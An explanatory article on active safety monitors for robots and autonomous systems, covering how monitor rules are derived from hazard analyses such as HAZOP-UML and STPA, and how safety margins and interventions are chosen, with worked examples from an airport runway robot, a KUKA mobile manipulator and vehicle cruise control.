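# Active safety monitors for robots and autonomous systems: how they work and how their rules are made

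## What a safety monitor is and how it keeps a robot safe

An active safety monitor is a component that watches a robot while it runs and intervenes when a hazardous situation arises. It is meant to prevent harm when there is a fault in the main controller, the software that plans and carries out the robot's tasks. Researchers have built or proposed monitors for machines such as tour-guide robots, drones and convoys of trucks. Masson, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* that monitoring is widely used, but few methods exist for systematically generating a monitor's rules.

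A 2016 accident illustrates what a monitor has to notice. On 7 July, a five-foot, 300-pound K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. According to the manufacturer, Knightscope (2016), the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. The boy then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. But in CNN's *300-pound mall robot runs over toddler* (2016), his mother said the robot drove straight into him, knocked him down and rolled over his right foot while she tried to push it back. The boy had a scrape and some swelling. Masson (2019) writes in a doctoral thesis, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, that the boy had already fallen and that the robot could not detect him on the ground, but neither the company's report nor the mother's account supports this.

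Knightscope added that the sensors registered no vibration alert and that the motors did not fault, which they would have done if the robot had met an obstacle. This does not settle the dispute, since a small child may be too light to trigger either signal. Both signals also appear only once the robot is touching something, which is too late to prevent a collision. To prevent one, a monitor must measure something earlier, such as the distance to the nearest object, and compare it with a limit.

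A year later another K5 fell down some steps into a fountain in Washington. According to the manufacturer, the robot skidded on loose bricks after an algorithm failed to detect the uneven surface (Keating, 2017, *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*). A check on the distance to obstacles would not have helped. A monitor covers only the hazards for which somebody has written a rule, so building one starts with a hazard analysis.

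### One cycle of a monitor

A monitor uses observations to measure or compute quantities such as speed, and interventions to act on the robot, for instance by braking or by blocking a command on its way to the motors. Safety rules specify which interventions to make in response to which observations. Masson's simplest example is a rule that applies the brakes if the platform goes too fast.

Every rule is based on a safety invariant, a condition on the observations that must always hold. For example, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) translates the requirement "the robot must not collide with a human" into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by its laser. The full set of rules for one invariant is called a strategy.

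Masson works through a speed limit for an airport robot. The French company Sterela was developing the robot to drive along runways at night and measure the brightness of the lamps. Its top speed is 1.4 metres per second while its sensor passes over the lamps. The invariant is v < v_max, where v is the robot's speed. Masson divides the possible speeds into three bands, with a safety margin below the limit. The table's limit of 1.4 metres per second and margin of 0.2 metres per second are illustrative.

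| State | Condition | Example (m/s) | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | v < v_max − margin | below 1.2 | leaves the main controller alone |
| Warning | v_max − margin ≤ v < v_max | from 1.2 up to 1.4 | brakes |
| Catastrophic | v ≥ v_max | 1.4 and above | too late: the invariant no longer holds |

Suppose a fault makes the main controller keep accelerating the robot. At 1.1 metres per second, the monitor does nothing. The next reading is 1.25, above the threshold of 1.2, so the monitor applies the brakes. When the speed drops to 1.15, the monitor releases the brakes and returns control to the main controller. If the fault persists, the cycle repeats and the robot's speed hovers around 1.2, which makes it drive badly but keeps it below the limit.

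This works because speed changes continuously. A robot cannot go from the safe band to the catastrophic one without passing through the warning band, so a monitor that blocks every step from warning to catastrophic keeps the robot out of the catastrophic band. Masson builds this assumption into the model by allowing speed only to stay in its band or move to a neighbouring one. Measurements of other quantities can skip a band. When a person steps out from behind a parked vehicle, for example, the distance reading can go from far to near between two measurements, and the argument then fails unless the designer has allowed for such cases.

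In Masson's model, a robot moving at 1.41 metres per second is in a catastrophic state, which the model treats as irreversible even though the robot has not yet hurt anyone and could in reality slow down again. The rules must therefore prevent the violation rather than repair it afterwards. Masson cites a less strict proposal, made by Kane and Koopman in 2013, to tolerate brief violations so that the robot shuts down less often.

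*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late for safe intervention. It recommends that designers specify, for each condition, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to declare the event resolved. The last item concerns the release, the least studied step of the cycle in this literature. Release is trivial for a speed limit, but it was less so after the collision in the shopping centre. By Knightscope's account, the K5 resumed its patrol once the boy's guardians had picked him up and the path was clear.

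### Why not remove the faults instead

A main controller without faults would need no monitor. Masson, following a classification by Avizienis and colleagues, lists ways to get closer to a fault-free controller. Engineers can prevent faults through disciplined design, remove them through testing and proof, and forecast which ones may occur and with what consequences. None of these methods eliminates every fault.

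Proof depends on a model, and no model of an unstructured environment is complete. Masson describes work by Fisher and colleagues, who used model checking (an automatic search through every behaviour of a finite model) to verify all the decisions an autonomous system could make. They could show that the system would never deliberately choose to move towards an unsafe situation, but it could still end up in one if its surroundings changed unexpectedly. Field tests are expensive, can damage the robot, and cover only a limited number of situations.

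The problem is older than robots with learned components. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, observed that many safety-critical systems still contain software errors after extensive verification. According to Ferreira and colleagues, neural networks make the problem worse because they learn from examples, so nobody has written down exactly what they should do. The networks can also be wrong with high confidence, so their confidence scores are a poor guide to when they are failing.

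Fault tolerance is meant to keep the faults that remain in a system from causing harm, by detecting errors and then recovering from them. Ways of doing this include monitors, redundant sensors, and backup programs that take over when the first one crashes.

A monitor is itself software and can have faults, so designers usually keep it simple. Engineers can thoroughly check a comparison between a measured speed and a constant, but not a planner or a neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says this limits how much of the system needs a high degree of trust, and notes that the same architecture is common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Simplicity guards against bugs in the monitor's code, but even a very simple monitor can have incomplete coverage, stale information and incorrect thresholds, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists among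 the ways monitors fail.

### Inside the controller or separate from it

Robot software often has three layers. A decisional layer makes plans, an executive layer turns them into sequences of tasks, and a functional layer commands the motors and reads the sensors. Designers can put a monitor in any of these layers. Masson's survey includes a system in which every hardware and software component of the functional layer has its own monitor. In another, by Py and Ingrand, the monitor replaces the executive layer, where it can block erroneous requests from the planner and interrupt functions already running.

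A monitor in such a position has access to plans, pending commands and the internal state of the components around it. It can therefore detect more kinds of error and do more about them than stop the robot. Masson concludes that monitors of this kind generally detect and recover better than independent ones. However, they can fail along with the software they belong to. In Kane and Koopman's proposal, for example, the robot responds to a violation by first attempting a soft stop, which the controller itself carries out. If the robot does not reach a safe state, a reliable hard stop follows. When the fault lies in the controller, only the hard stop is available.

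An independent monitor is separate from the control software and has its own means of observing the robot and acting on it. In 2003, Tomatis and colleagues described a tour-guide robot that worked for five months with a monitor on separate hardware. The monitor could observe little and had few ways to intervene, but no fault in the main software could disable it. Masson treats such a monitor as the last barrier when every other mechanism has failed. Because of this role, designers keep it simple and assign it a high integrity level (a graded requirement on how reliably a safety function must work). A robot can have monitors of both kinds.

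A monitor may be only partly independent of the controller, however. One monitor in Masson's survey, by Woodman and colleagues, filters commands to the motors and can stop the robot, but it gets its information about the world from the same source as the controller. If that source misses a pedestrian, both the monitor and the controller will too. Ferreira and colleagues see this as a general weakness of traditional monitors, which check the robot's decisions but often assume that its perception is correct. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, concludes that engineers have to test safeguards together as well as one by one, because one shared failure can disable several of them.

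A separate monitor can at least respond when a sensor is known to be faulty. Casimiro and colleagues, also in Masson's survey, proposed a monitor on a dedicated circuit board. It adjusts the safety distances when the distance sensor is defective, so the robot can keep working at a reduced level of service.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a separate monitor draws heavily on computer security. Secure systems often rely on a security kernel, a small component that guarantees the security of the whole system however badly the other programs behave. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety. He concluded that it partly could, because a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. These faults are wrong actions, as opposed to failures to take necessary ones.

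Blocking a command to accelerate prevents a wrong action, but if a robot is already rolling down a ramp, something has to apply the brakes. An active monitor must therefore be able to take actions of its own as well as refuse commands.

Wika and Knight developed the safety kernel into a software architecture. Their kernel enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so engineers can verify a small kernel instead of a large application. Similar components have gone by other names. Masson traces "safety bag" to Klein in 1991, "guardian agent" to Fox and Das in 2000, and "emergency layer" to Haddadin and colleagues in 2011, and uses all three terms for a monitor separate from the control software.

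### Monitors that only report

A second line of research, runtime verification, uses the word "monitor" in a wider sense. It checks one run of a system against a formally stated property, either online, while the robot is working, or offline, from a recording (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026, *ROSMonitoring in Action*). The check outputs a verdict, and *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) describes three: the run satisfies the property, violates it, or is so far inconclusive.

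Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which examines all possible executions of a model, and their number can explode as the system grows. Runtime verification is much less demanding because a monitor examines only the current execution and can treat the system as a black box. However, it provides no information about executions that did not happen.

When a monitor changes what the system does, instead of only giving a verdict, researchers call this runtime enforcement. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with a car's cruise control. The car ahead drives at a constant 50 kilometres per hour. The car behind starts 95 metres back at 10 metres per second, and its cruise control must keep the gap above 10 metres. Its faulty controller commands acceleration at 1, 2, 3 and 9 seconds, and without enforcement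 the gap eventually falls below the limit.

The enforcer allows acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres. It delays the first acceleration command until 1.29 seconds, when the faster car ahead has drawn far enough away, and lets the next two through. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres again. The controller has no command due then, so the enforcer inserts its own to hold the speed constant. It suppresses the acceleration command at 9 seconds, when the gap is down to 79 metres. At about 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down, and the gap never reaches the limit.

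Intervening on messages takes more care than reading them. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built a monitor for ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, and tried it on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. One of its rules allows the robot to drive only while the arm is in a safe position. If a request to drive breaks the rule, the monitor sends back a refusal, because the program that sent the request would wait forever for a reply if the monitor deleted it. Once the robot has accepted the request, the monitor has to order a cancellation instead. Suppressing the progress messages at that stage would hide the movement from the program that asked for it but would not stop the robot.

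Masson separates runtime verification from the tradition that produced the speed limit above. Runtime verification mostly checks whether events come in the right order and at the right time, while monitors for safety-critical control keep physical quantities inside an envelope. The two overlap in the cruise control example, where the enforcer edits a sequence of commands but chooses when to do so based on a distance. In both traditions, a monitor is active if it can change what the robot does next.

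### When nobody is there to restart the robot

The best-known intervention is to switch the machine off, and for many machines this is enough. A technician then finds the cause and restarts the machine. Masson mentions the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where the safety system can only shut down the whole installation. The engineers there worried about false alarms but not about justified shutdowns, because people were available to deal with those.

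An autonomous robot may have no such people nearby. Every shutdown, even a justified one, then halts the mission until somebody travels to the robot. Even so, *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where Masson worked, notes that existing monitors have only a very limited set of interventions, such as an irreversible power cut. The laboratory prefers temporary interventions, such as the brake in the speed example, which the monitor switches on and off as the robot's state changes.

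*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that take their plans from a large language model. After any violation, the monitor halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner cannot override a detected violation. A halt that nothing in the robot can undo is a sensible precaution when nobody fully trusts the planner. It causes little trouble in a laboratory, but it would strand a robot in the middle of a field.

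Even a successful stop may leave work to do. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug towards an area it may not enter. Blocking the movement keeps the robot out but leaves it holding the mug. It may be able to set the mug down if a suitable surface is within reach. Before the robot continues, something has to check that the area is clear and the load is stable. If the check fails, the robot needs human help or has to give up the task.

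The airport robot combines most of these difficulties. It works at night, typically between one and four in the morning, and its operator, who cannot see the robot, follows the mission on a tablet from the end of the runway. Under one of its rules, the monitor stops the robot completely when it comes too close to a prohibited zone. This keeps the robot out of the zone but leaves it standing where it is until a person moves and restarts it. Air traffic controllers may need to reopen that runway at short notice for an emergency landing. To make sure the monitor has not replaced one danger with another, its designers have to check that the robot can still do its work under the rules, a property known as permissiveness.

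## Turning a hazard analysis into conditions the monitor can check

The rule that stops the airport robot near a prohibited zone came from a hazard analysis that Masson's team did before the robot's design was final. They used HAZOP-UML, a method from LAAS-CNRS in which an analyst goes through every step of a task and asks how it could go wrong.

### How HAZOP-UML works

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability, comes from the process industries. Analysts combine a quantity in the plant with a guide word and ask what the combination would mean. "Temperature" with "more" means the temperature is too high, and "flow" with "reverse" means a product is flowing backwards. A robot working among people has no such obvious quantities to start from, so Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, applies the guide words to elements of diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling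 Language), a standard notation that software engineers often use at the start of a project anyway.

For each task, the analyst lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram then shows the task as a series of messages between people and the robot, such as button presses, spoken commands or physical pushes. One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. The conditions for standing up include "the robot is in front of the patient", and one of the messages is the force the patient exerts on the handles.

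Six guide words apply to a condition: no, other than, as well as, part of, early and late. "No" means that the robot does not check the condition. If it does not check the walker's position, for example, the patient may try to stand while the walker is in the wrong place, and may fall. Messages can go wrong in more ways than conditions, and Guiochet's table for them has 29 combinations. A message can be missing, come too late or out of order, reach the wrong recipient or carry the wrong values.

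For each deviation that makes sense, the analyst records its effects on the task and in the real world, the worst-case severity, possible causes and a recommendation. The analyst usually leaves out likelihood because it is too complex or impossible to estimate. One person can do most of the work, and robot engineers and other experts then check the diagrams and the results. Each of the three projects in Guiochet's paper took less than half a month of one person's time.

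### One row in full: the wrong map

The diagram of the airport robot's mission has 15 messages. The operator loads a map, defines the mission and starts it. The robot drives to the runway, follows the line of lamps on one side, turns round, follows the other side and returns to base, where the operator loads the report.

The first message is "load map". Combined with "other than", it gives the deviation that the operator loads the wrong map. The robot then plans its route on that map. It may fail to carry out the mission or drive through a prohibited zone, so Masson rates the severity as high. The recommendation is to mark the prohibited zones so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and to monitor its distance to them.

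The marking matters as much as the monitoring. If the monitor calculated the distance from the loaded map alone, the operator's mistake would mislead it along with the main controller. Two other rows from the same table led to different kinds of protection:

| Message | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load map | Other than | The operator loads the wrong map | The robot drives through a prohibited zone | Mark the zones and monitor the distance to them |
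| Move to runway 1 | Other than | The robot goes to another runway | It collides with a plane on a runway open for landing | The control tower validates the mission and the operator checks the runway |
| Follow line | No | The robot does not follow the line of lamps | It collides with a lamp | Build in collision avoidance |

### From 1,623 deviations to four hazards for the monitor

The full model of the airport robot has 47 messages and 24 conditions. Guiochet's tables have 29 combinations for each message and six for each condition, which would give about 1,500 combinations for this model. One combination can produce several deviations, and Masson's team analysed 1,623 deviations. They found a meaningful interpretation for 226 of these and gave 97 a severity above zero.

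Many rows end in the same harm, so the 97 came down to ten hazards:

| Hazard | What deals with it |
|---|---|
| Runway open to planes | Operating rule |
| Battery charge not sufficient | Operating rule |
| Lights not correctly verified | Operating rule |
| Operator unavailable | Operating rule |
| Robot falls during loading or unloading | Operating rule |
| Debris left on the runway | Mechanical structure |
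| Dangerous velocity | Monitor |
| Impossible to free the runway | Monitor |
| Movement in an unauthorised zone | Monitor |
| Collision with an obstacle | Monitor |

The monitor therefore addresses four of the ten hazards. Preventing five of the others depends on people following a procedure. For example, the control tower has to validate the runway before the robot starts, to make sure no plane will land there and nobody else will be working on it. The remaining hazard, debris, has to be addressed in the robot's mechanical design.

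A large number of deviations does not make an analysis thorough. Guiochet gives figures for two similar robots, both mobile platforms with an arm, analysed by different people. In the PHRIENDS project, the analyst interpreted 589 of 1,397 message deviations (42%) and found 21 hazards. In the later SAPHARI project, the analyst interpreted 87 of 2,196 (4%) but found 28 hazards. Guiochet acknowledges that analysts read the guide words differently but argues that this does not matter as long as they eventually find all the hazards. However, nobody can confirm that they have, because no single technique finds every hazard, as Guiochet also says.

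### Writing a hazard as an invariant

A monitor can't evaluate a description like "dangerous velocity", so Masson writes each invariant as a comparison between observable quantities and fixed thresholds. The speed invariant is v < v_max, from the previous section, and there is a similar limit on how fast the robot turns. The invariant for the unauthorised zone is d ≥ d_c, where d is the distance to the zone and the robot counts as inside it if d is less than d_c.

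Some invariants combine two quantities. The KUKA robot is a mobile platform with an arm that carries boxes of parts around a factory, in areas that workers can freely enter. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, present the rule that its arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform moves. As a formula, this becomes

(arm folded) or (v < V₀)

so "moves" has turned into "moves at speed V₀ or faster". Somebody had to decide which speed is dangerous with the arm out, and the guide words do not provide that number.

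### When the monitor cannot observe the hazard

No sensor measures whether a runway can be cleared, so Masson's team changed the emergency plan and then narrowed the hazard to get a condition the monitor could check.

The original plan was for the robot to drive itself off the runway if a plane had to land. The analysis showed that relying on this would require certifying the navigation, battery, sensors and motors. Battery charge is hard to measure precisely, so the robot could run out of power on the way. The team decided that the operator should fetch the robot instead.

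To free the runway, the operator has to know where the robot is, even at night and out of sight. The team therefore turned the hazard "impossible to free the runway" into the invariant "the location of the robot must be known at any time". The robot regularly sends its position to the operator. The team assumed that this position is correct, which requires a high integrity level for the positioning and the communication. Under that assumption, the operator can lose track of the robot only if the connection is lost, so the team changed the invariant to "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational".

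The monitor can check this using the time since the connection was lost and whether the robot is moving. It stops the robot as soon as the connection drops, so the last position the operator received stays roughly correct.

The final invariant is easier to check than the hazard but covers less. Even if the robot never moves without communication, the runway stays blocked when the operator cannot reach the robot in time. "Operator unavailable" is one of the ten hazards, and only an operating rule deals with it. The monitor's protection against a blocked runway therefore depends on a rule that the monitor cannot enforce.

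Masson writes that no method exists for this step. The analyst looks for the circumstances that lead to a hazard, picks out those the monitor can observe, and rewrites them as invariants. The work is manual and relies on expertise, and some circumstances may be impossible to express as invariants. This step is a weak point in an otherwise systematic process. The guide words make the analyst consider every message, and software can later check whether a set of rules enforces an invariant, but neither can establish that "no movement without communication" is a good substitute for "the runway can be freed".

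### The KUKA robot: 13 invariants, 7 of them monitored

LAAS-CNRS analysed the KUKA robot in the SAPHARI project, using 54 conditions and 122 messages. In their presentation, Masson and Machin count 100 rows with a severity above zero. One row applies the guide word "no" to the parameters the robot uses to calculate the arm's path back to its home position. The resulting path doesn't keep an open box level, and parts fall on a person. The corresponding invariant is that a gripped box must not tilt beyond a set angle.

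The analysis led to 13 invariants, and the monitor could handle seven of them. The airport robot's four out of ten refers to hazards before anyone had rewritten them, so the two counts are not directly comparable. In both projects, though, a large share of the list needed other protection.

### STPA: starting from unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as control problems rather than chains of component failures. As *RL-STPA* (2026) describes the method, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Next, the analyst looks for commands that could lead to a hazard, called "unsafe control actions", works out why a controller might issue them, and derives safety requirements. These steps fit engineered components, but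 *RL-STPA* argues that analysts have to reinterpret them when the controller is a trained neural network.

A control action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, provides it when it should not, provides it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Which of these is dangerous depends on the context. Braking prevents a crash when a pedestrian steps out, but unexpected braking on a clear road is a hazard. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a systematic way to go through the contexts. For each control action, the analyst makes a table of the possible combinations of values of the relevant variables and decides whether providing or withholding the action would be hazardous in each. The resulting table is close to a list of monitor rules.

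Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, took this route for a car's automatic emergency brake. Their partial list has 15 unsafe control actions. One is that the brake controller brakes without updating the status signal it sends to the speed controller, which then keeps the throttle open while the brakes are on. The team identified three possible causes of this conflict between brake and throttle, and wrote a check for each:

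| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the brake status | If the status shows braking, the throttle must be released |
| Messages between the controllers arrive late | The time between two messages must stay below a limit |
| The brake controller does not update its status | If the car decelerates beyond a limit, the status must show braking |

The team then tried the checks in simulation. When they corrupted the brake status, the distance to the obstacle fell to 1.9 metres after four seconds, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The check on the brake controller detected the fault much earlier. The other two checks missed it because the speed controller was responding correctly to a false signal and the network was working normally. In a second test, an attacker's messages delayed the network traffic, and the network check raised the alarm before a check on the braking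 logic did.

The results support placing checks close to where faults start, but they do not show that STPA found the right faults, because the team injected the same kinds of fault their analysis had predicted. The experiments also measured only detection, and the monitors did not intervene to keep the car at a safe distance.

An active monitor derived from the same theory comes from Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the pump, using rules of the form

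always: (φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₘ) implies not u

Here u is a command, and each φ compares a measured quantity, or its rate of change, with a threshold. For example, a rule could forbid more insulin while blood glucose is low and falling. A second list gives the safe commands for each dangerous context and how soon the monitor must issue one.

Analysts define the accidents, hazards and relevant variables by hand, with help from clinicians. A program can then list every combination of context and command, and simulation can help identify which are dangerous. An optimisation program fits the exact thresholds to each patient using simulated runs with injected faults, so the analysts do not need to know them.

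Zhou and colleagues tested two control systems on 20 simulated patient profiles and compared their monitor with others based on medical guidelines, predictive models and machine learning. Their monitor improved the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms, by up to 1.4 times. It mitigated hazards only 54% of the time, even though its rules were fitted to each patient and the researchers assumed the sensor readings were correct.

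STPA-derived rules mostly concern commands and internal signals, whereas the airport robot's invariants concern the robot's state. A rule about a command can stop a mistake before the robot's state changes. But the check on the brake status requires access to signals inside the control software, which an independent monitor may not have. A speed limit applies whatever the cause, even if the robot rolls down a ramp without any command. STPA covers that case only if the analyst has listed the missing brake command.

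Guiochet objects that STPA does not model scenarios and represents users as "controllers", which makes interactions between people and robots unclear. Guiochet developed the rival method, and the objection is not based on a test of both methods on the same robot.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays, which staff can't do because of the radiation. They drew the procedure as a UML diagram and applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP that uses the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. They then used STPA to look for unsafe control actions between the robot and its users. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or people misreading the state of the system while every component worked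 as intended, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would have missed them.

### Signs of a poor analysis

A monitor can check an invariant only if it can measure every quantity in it. The airport robot's measuring arm must pass over low lamps, but its two original laser sensors could not tell a lamp from a person, so the designers added a third sensor. Masson notes that writing invariants formally can expose such gaps in sensing early. If a list of invariants does not say which sensor supplies each quantity, nobody has yet checked it for these gaps.

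**Invariants with no available intervention.** The KUKA robot's monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not control the gripper, so it could not prevent the robot from picking up a box with the gripper already tilted. The team weakened the invariant to apply only outside the storage area. According to the industrial partner, parts dropped inside that area would fall from a low height and do less harm. The team also explored letting the monitor lock the gripper, which made it possible to keep the original invariant. Masson considers weakening undesirable because it directly reduces safety. An exception to an invariant therefore needs a justification based on the hazard, and the lack of an intervention is not enough reason to add one.

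Hazards that are missing because nobody modelled the task are the hardest to notice, since they have no row in the table. For the MIRAS walker, safety analysts and robot experts had drawn up a preliminary list of hazards in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found every hazard on that list and others, including the danger that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. That hazard came up only once, in the analysis of the conditions. If the diagrams had left out that task, no guide word would have revealed the hazard.

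Analysts can easily leave out the surroundings too. Guiochet acknowledges that the diagrams do not explicitly describe conditions such as the level of light, which can change both the deviations and their consequences. A diagram of the K5's patrol would not show loose bricks like those the robot skidded on. HAZOP-UML also leaves out hazards unrelated to the robot's tasks, such as electric shocks and sharp edges, so designers need other methods for those.

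A sound analysis can also go out of date. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that the findings of a design-stage analysis depend on how closely the finished system follows the design. In Guiochet's projects, the developers and the safety analysts used the same diagrams, which made it easier to update the hazard tables when the design changed.

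## Setting safety margins and choosing how the monitor intervenes

The monitor has to act before the robot reaches the limit set by an invariant, because sensors take time to register a change and brakes take time to work. The designer has to decide how early the monitor acts and how it intervenes. These choices depend on each other, since a slower intervention needs a wider safety margin.

### How wide the margin has to be

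Masson bases the margin on a worst-case analysis of how far the robot could get between crossing the threshold and the intervention taking effect. This depends on the robot's physics and on how quickly the monitor detects the crossing and reacts.

In the speed example, the monitor brakes at 1.2 m/s to protect a limit of 1.4 m/s. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to start working. If a fault makes the motors accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the robot gains 0.15 m/s in that time, which leaves 0.05 m/s for errors in the speed reading. If the robot instead rolls freely down a 10% slope, it gains about 0.3 m/s and exceeds the limit. The designer then needs a wider margin, a faster reaction or a rule that keeps the robot off slopes.

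The reaction time includes the wait between sensor readings. If a sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the robot may cross the threshold just after one, so the worst case includes the full 0.1 seconds until the next. A monitor that waits for three readings in a row, to avoid braking for a stray reflection, adds another 0.2 seconds. Processing, sending the command and building up brake pressure also take time.

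The margin for a prohibited zone is a distance. The zone doesn't move, so only the robot's own motion can close the gap between them. At 1.4 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop. The designer must also add the error in the robot's position, because the monitor calculates the distance from that position and the stored location of the zone. If the position can be wrong by half a metre, the margin grows to 1.9 metres.

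### The protective separation distance

People move, so a margin around the robot has to allow for their travel too. The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Its content is now part of the standard ISO 10218-2:2025. The specification defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot:

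S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The airport robot shows how the terms work, although the specification was not written for runways. An operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is there, so Masson considers only pedestrians, walking at up to 5 kilometres per hour (1.39 metres per second). The reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the braking rate of 1 m/s² are again illustrative. From its top speed of 1.4 metres per second, the robot needs 1.4 seconds to brake to a standstill, or 1.7 seconds including the reaction time.

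| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.39 × 1.7 = 2.36 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before its brakes start to work | 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 1.4² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.98 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach towards the robot before the sensor detects it | not yet included |
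| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | not yet included |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | not yet included |

The first three terms add up to about 3.8 metres. The person's movement accounts for more than 60% of this, so a threshold based only on the robot's 1.4-metre stopping distance would be far too low. A laser near the ground detects a person's legs but not an outstretched arm. Adding the other terms, 0.85 metres for the arm and 0.15 metres for the two position errors, would raise the threshold to about 4.8 metres.

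The next table leaves those three terms out again and changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Robot travels | Person travels | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.40 m | 2.36 m | 3.8 m |
| Reaction takes 0.6 s | 1.82 m | 2.78 m | 4.6 m |
| Wet floor halves braking to 0.5 m/s² | 2.38 m | 4.31 m | 6.7 m |
| Robot drives at 0.7 m/s | 0.46 m | 1.39 m | 1.8 m |
| Person runs at 4 m/s | 1.40 m | 6.80 m | 8.2 m |

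Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds about 0.28 metres to the required separation, because both the robot and the person keep moving. A wet floor adds more, because it doubles the braking distance and gives the person another 1.4 seconds to approach. On a wet floor, a monitor with a threshold of 3.8 metres would detect the person on time and brake correctly but still fail to prevent a collision.

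The assumed walking speed also limits what the margin covers. ISO/TS 15066 uses 1.6 metres per second when nothing measures the person's speed, which would give a threshold of 4.1 metres here. The approach speeds behind such calculations come from ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010), which gives values for walking and arm movements but does not consider running, jumping or falling. According to Knightscope, the boy in the shopping centre was running. The margin depends even more on the operating rule about vehicles. If someone broke that rule and drove towards the robot at 30 kilometres per hour, the threshold would have to be nearly 16 metres.

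Engineers can check the result on the real machine. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes a test that measures the gap between the robot and an obstacle after a full stop. Unless the risk assessment sets another value, the gap must be at least C + Z_d + S_h. This sum leaves out the robot's travel because the robot has already stopped. For the airport robot, S_h is 2.4 metres, so the gap would have to be at least 2.4 metres plus C and Z_d.

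A single wide margin around every object would stop the airport robot from doing its job, because its sensor has to pass 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. Masson's model therefore has separate rules for low and high obstacles. The sensor may pass over a low obstacle, but the platform must not touch it. Neither may touch a high obstacle. This works only because the model assumes low obstacles stand still. The model also counts a collision as catastrophic only if the robot is moving, so that the operator can walk up to a stationary robot and touch it.

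### What the monitor can do

Masson divides interventions into safety actions and interlocks. A safety action can bring the robot back to a safe state, such as by braking to below 1.2 metres per second. An interlock prevents a change and leaves the robot in the warning state. On the KUKA robot, for example, the monitor could stop the arm from extending while the platform drives fast. This lets the platform keep driving, but the protection lasts only as long as the interlock stays on.

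Slowing down is milder than stopping, and it shrinks the margin the robot needs. At half speed, the airport robot's threshold falls from 3.8 to 1.8 metres, so it could keep working when people are closer. The robot must start slowing early enough to reach the lower speed before the smaller threshold applies.

Some machines have to move to get out of danger. Masson describes a system for drone swarms in which a central component plans routes around known hazards. Each drone also has its own collision avoidance, which calculates quick "reflex movements" when an unforeseen obstacle appears.

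A helicopter needs a longer manoeuvre, and calculating one during an emergency may take too long. Arora and colleagues, also in Masson's survey, calculated a library of emergency trajectories before the flight, from which the safety system selects one in an emergency. The developers don't need to certify the whole flight planner, but they must still certify the component that flies the trajectory and guarantee that the trajectory ends in a safe state.

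Cars need similar plans for stopping, but the destination isn't fixed because many places at the side of the road may be suitable. In a 2018 paper, *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Svensson, Masson and colleagues treated the choice as an optimal control problem, in which a program searches for the sequence of controls with the lowest total penalty. The designer has to choose what to penalize, such as hard braking or stopping in a traffic lane.

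The monitor can also hand control to a person. Durand and colleagues proposed reducing a robot's autonomy after a failure so that an operator takes over the tasks the robot can no longer do. This suits a robot that has already reached a stable state, but not the example above, in which the robot and the pedestrian would meet in less than two seconds and the operator cannot see either of them.

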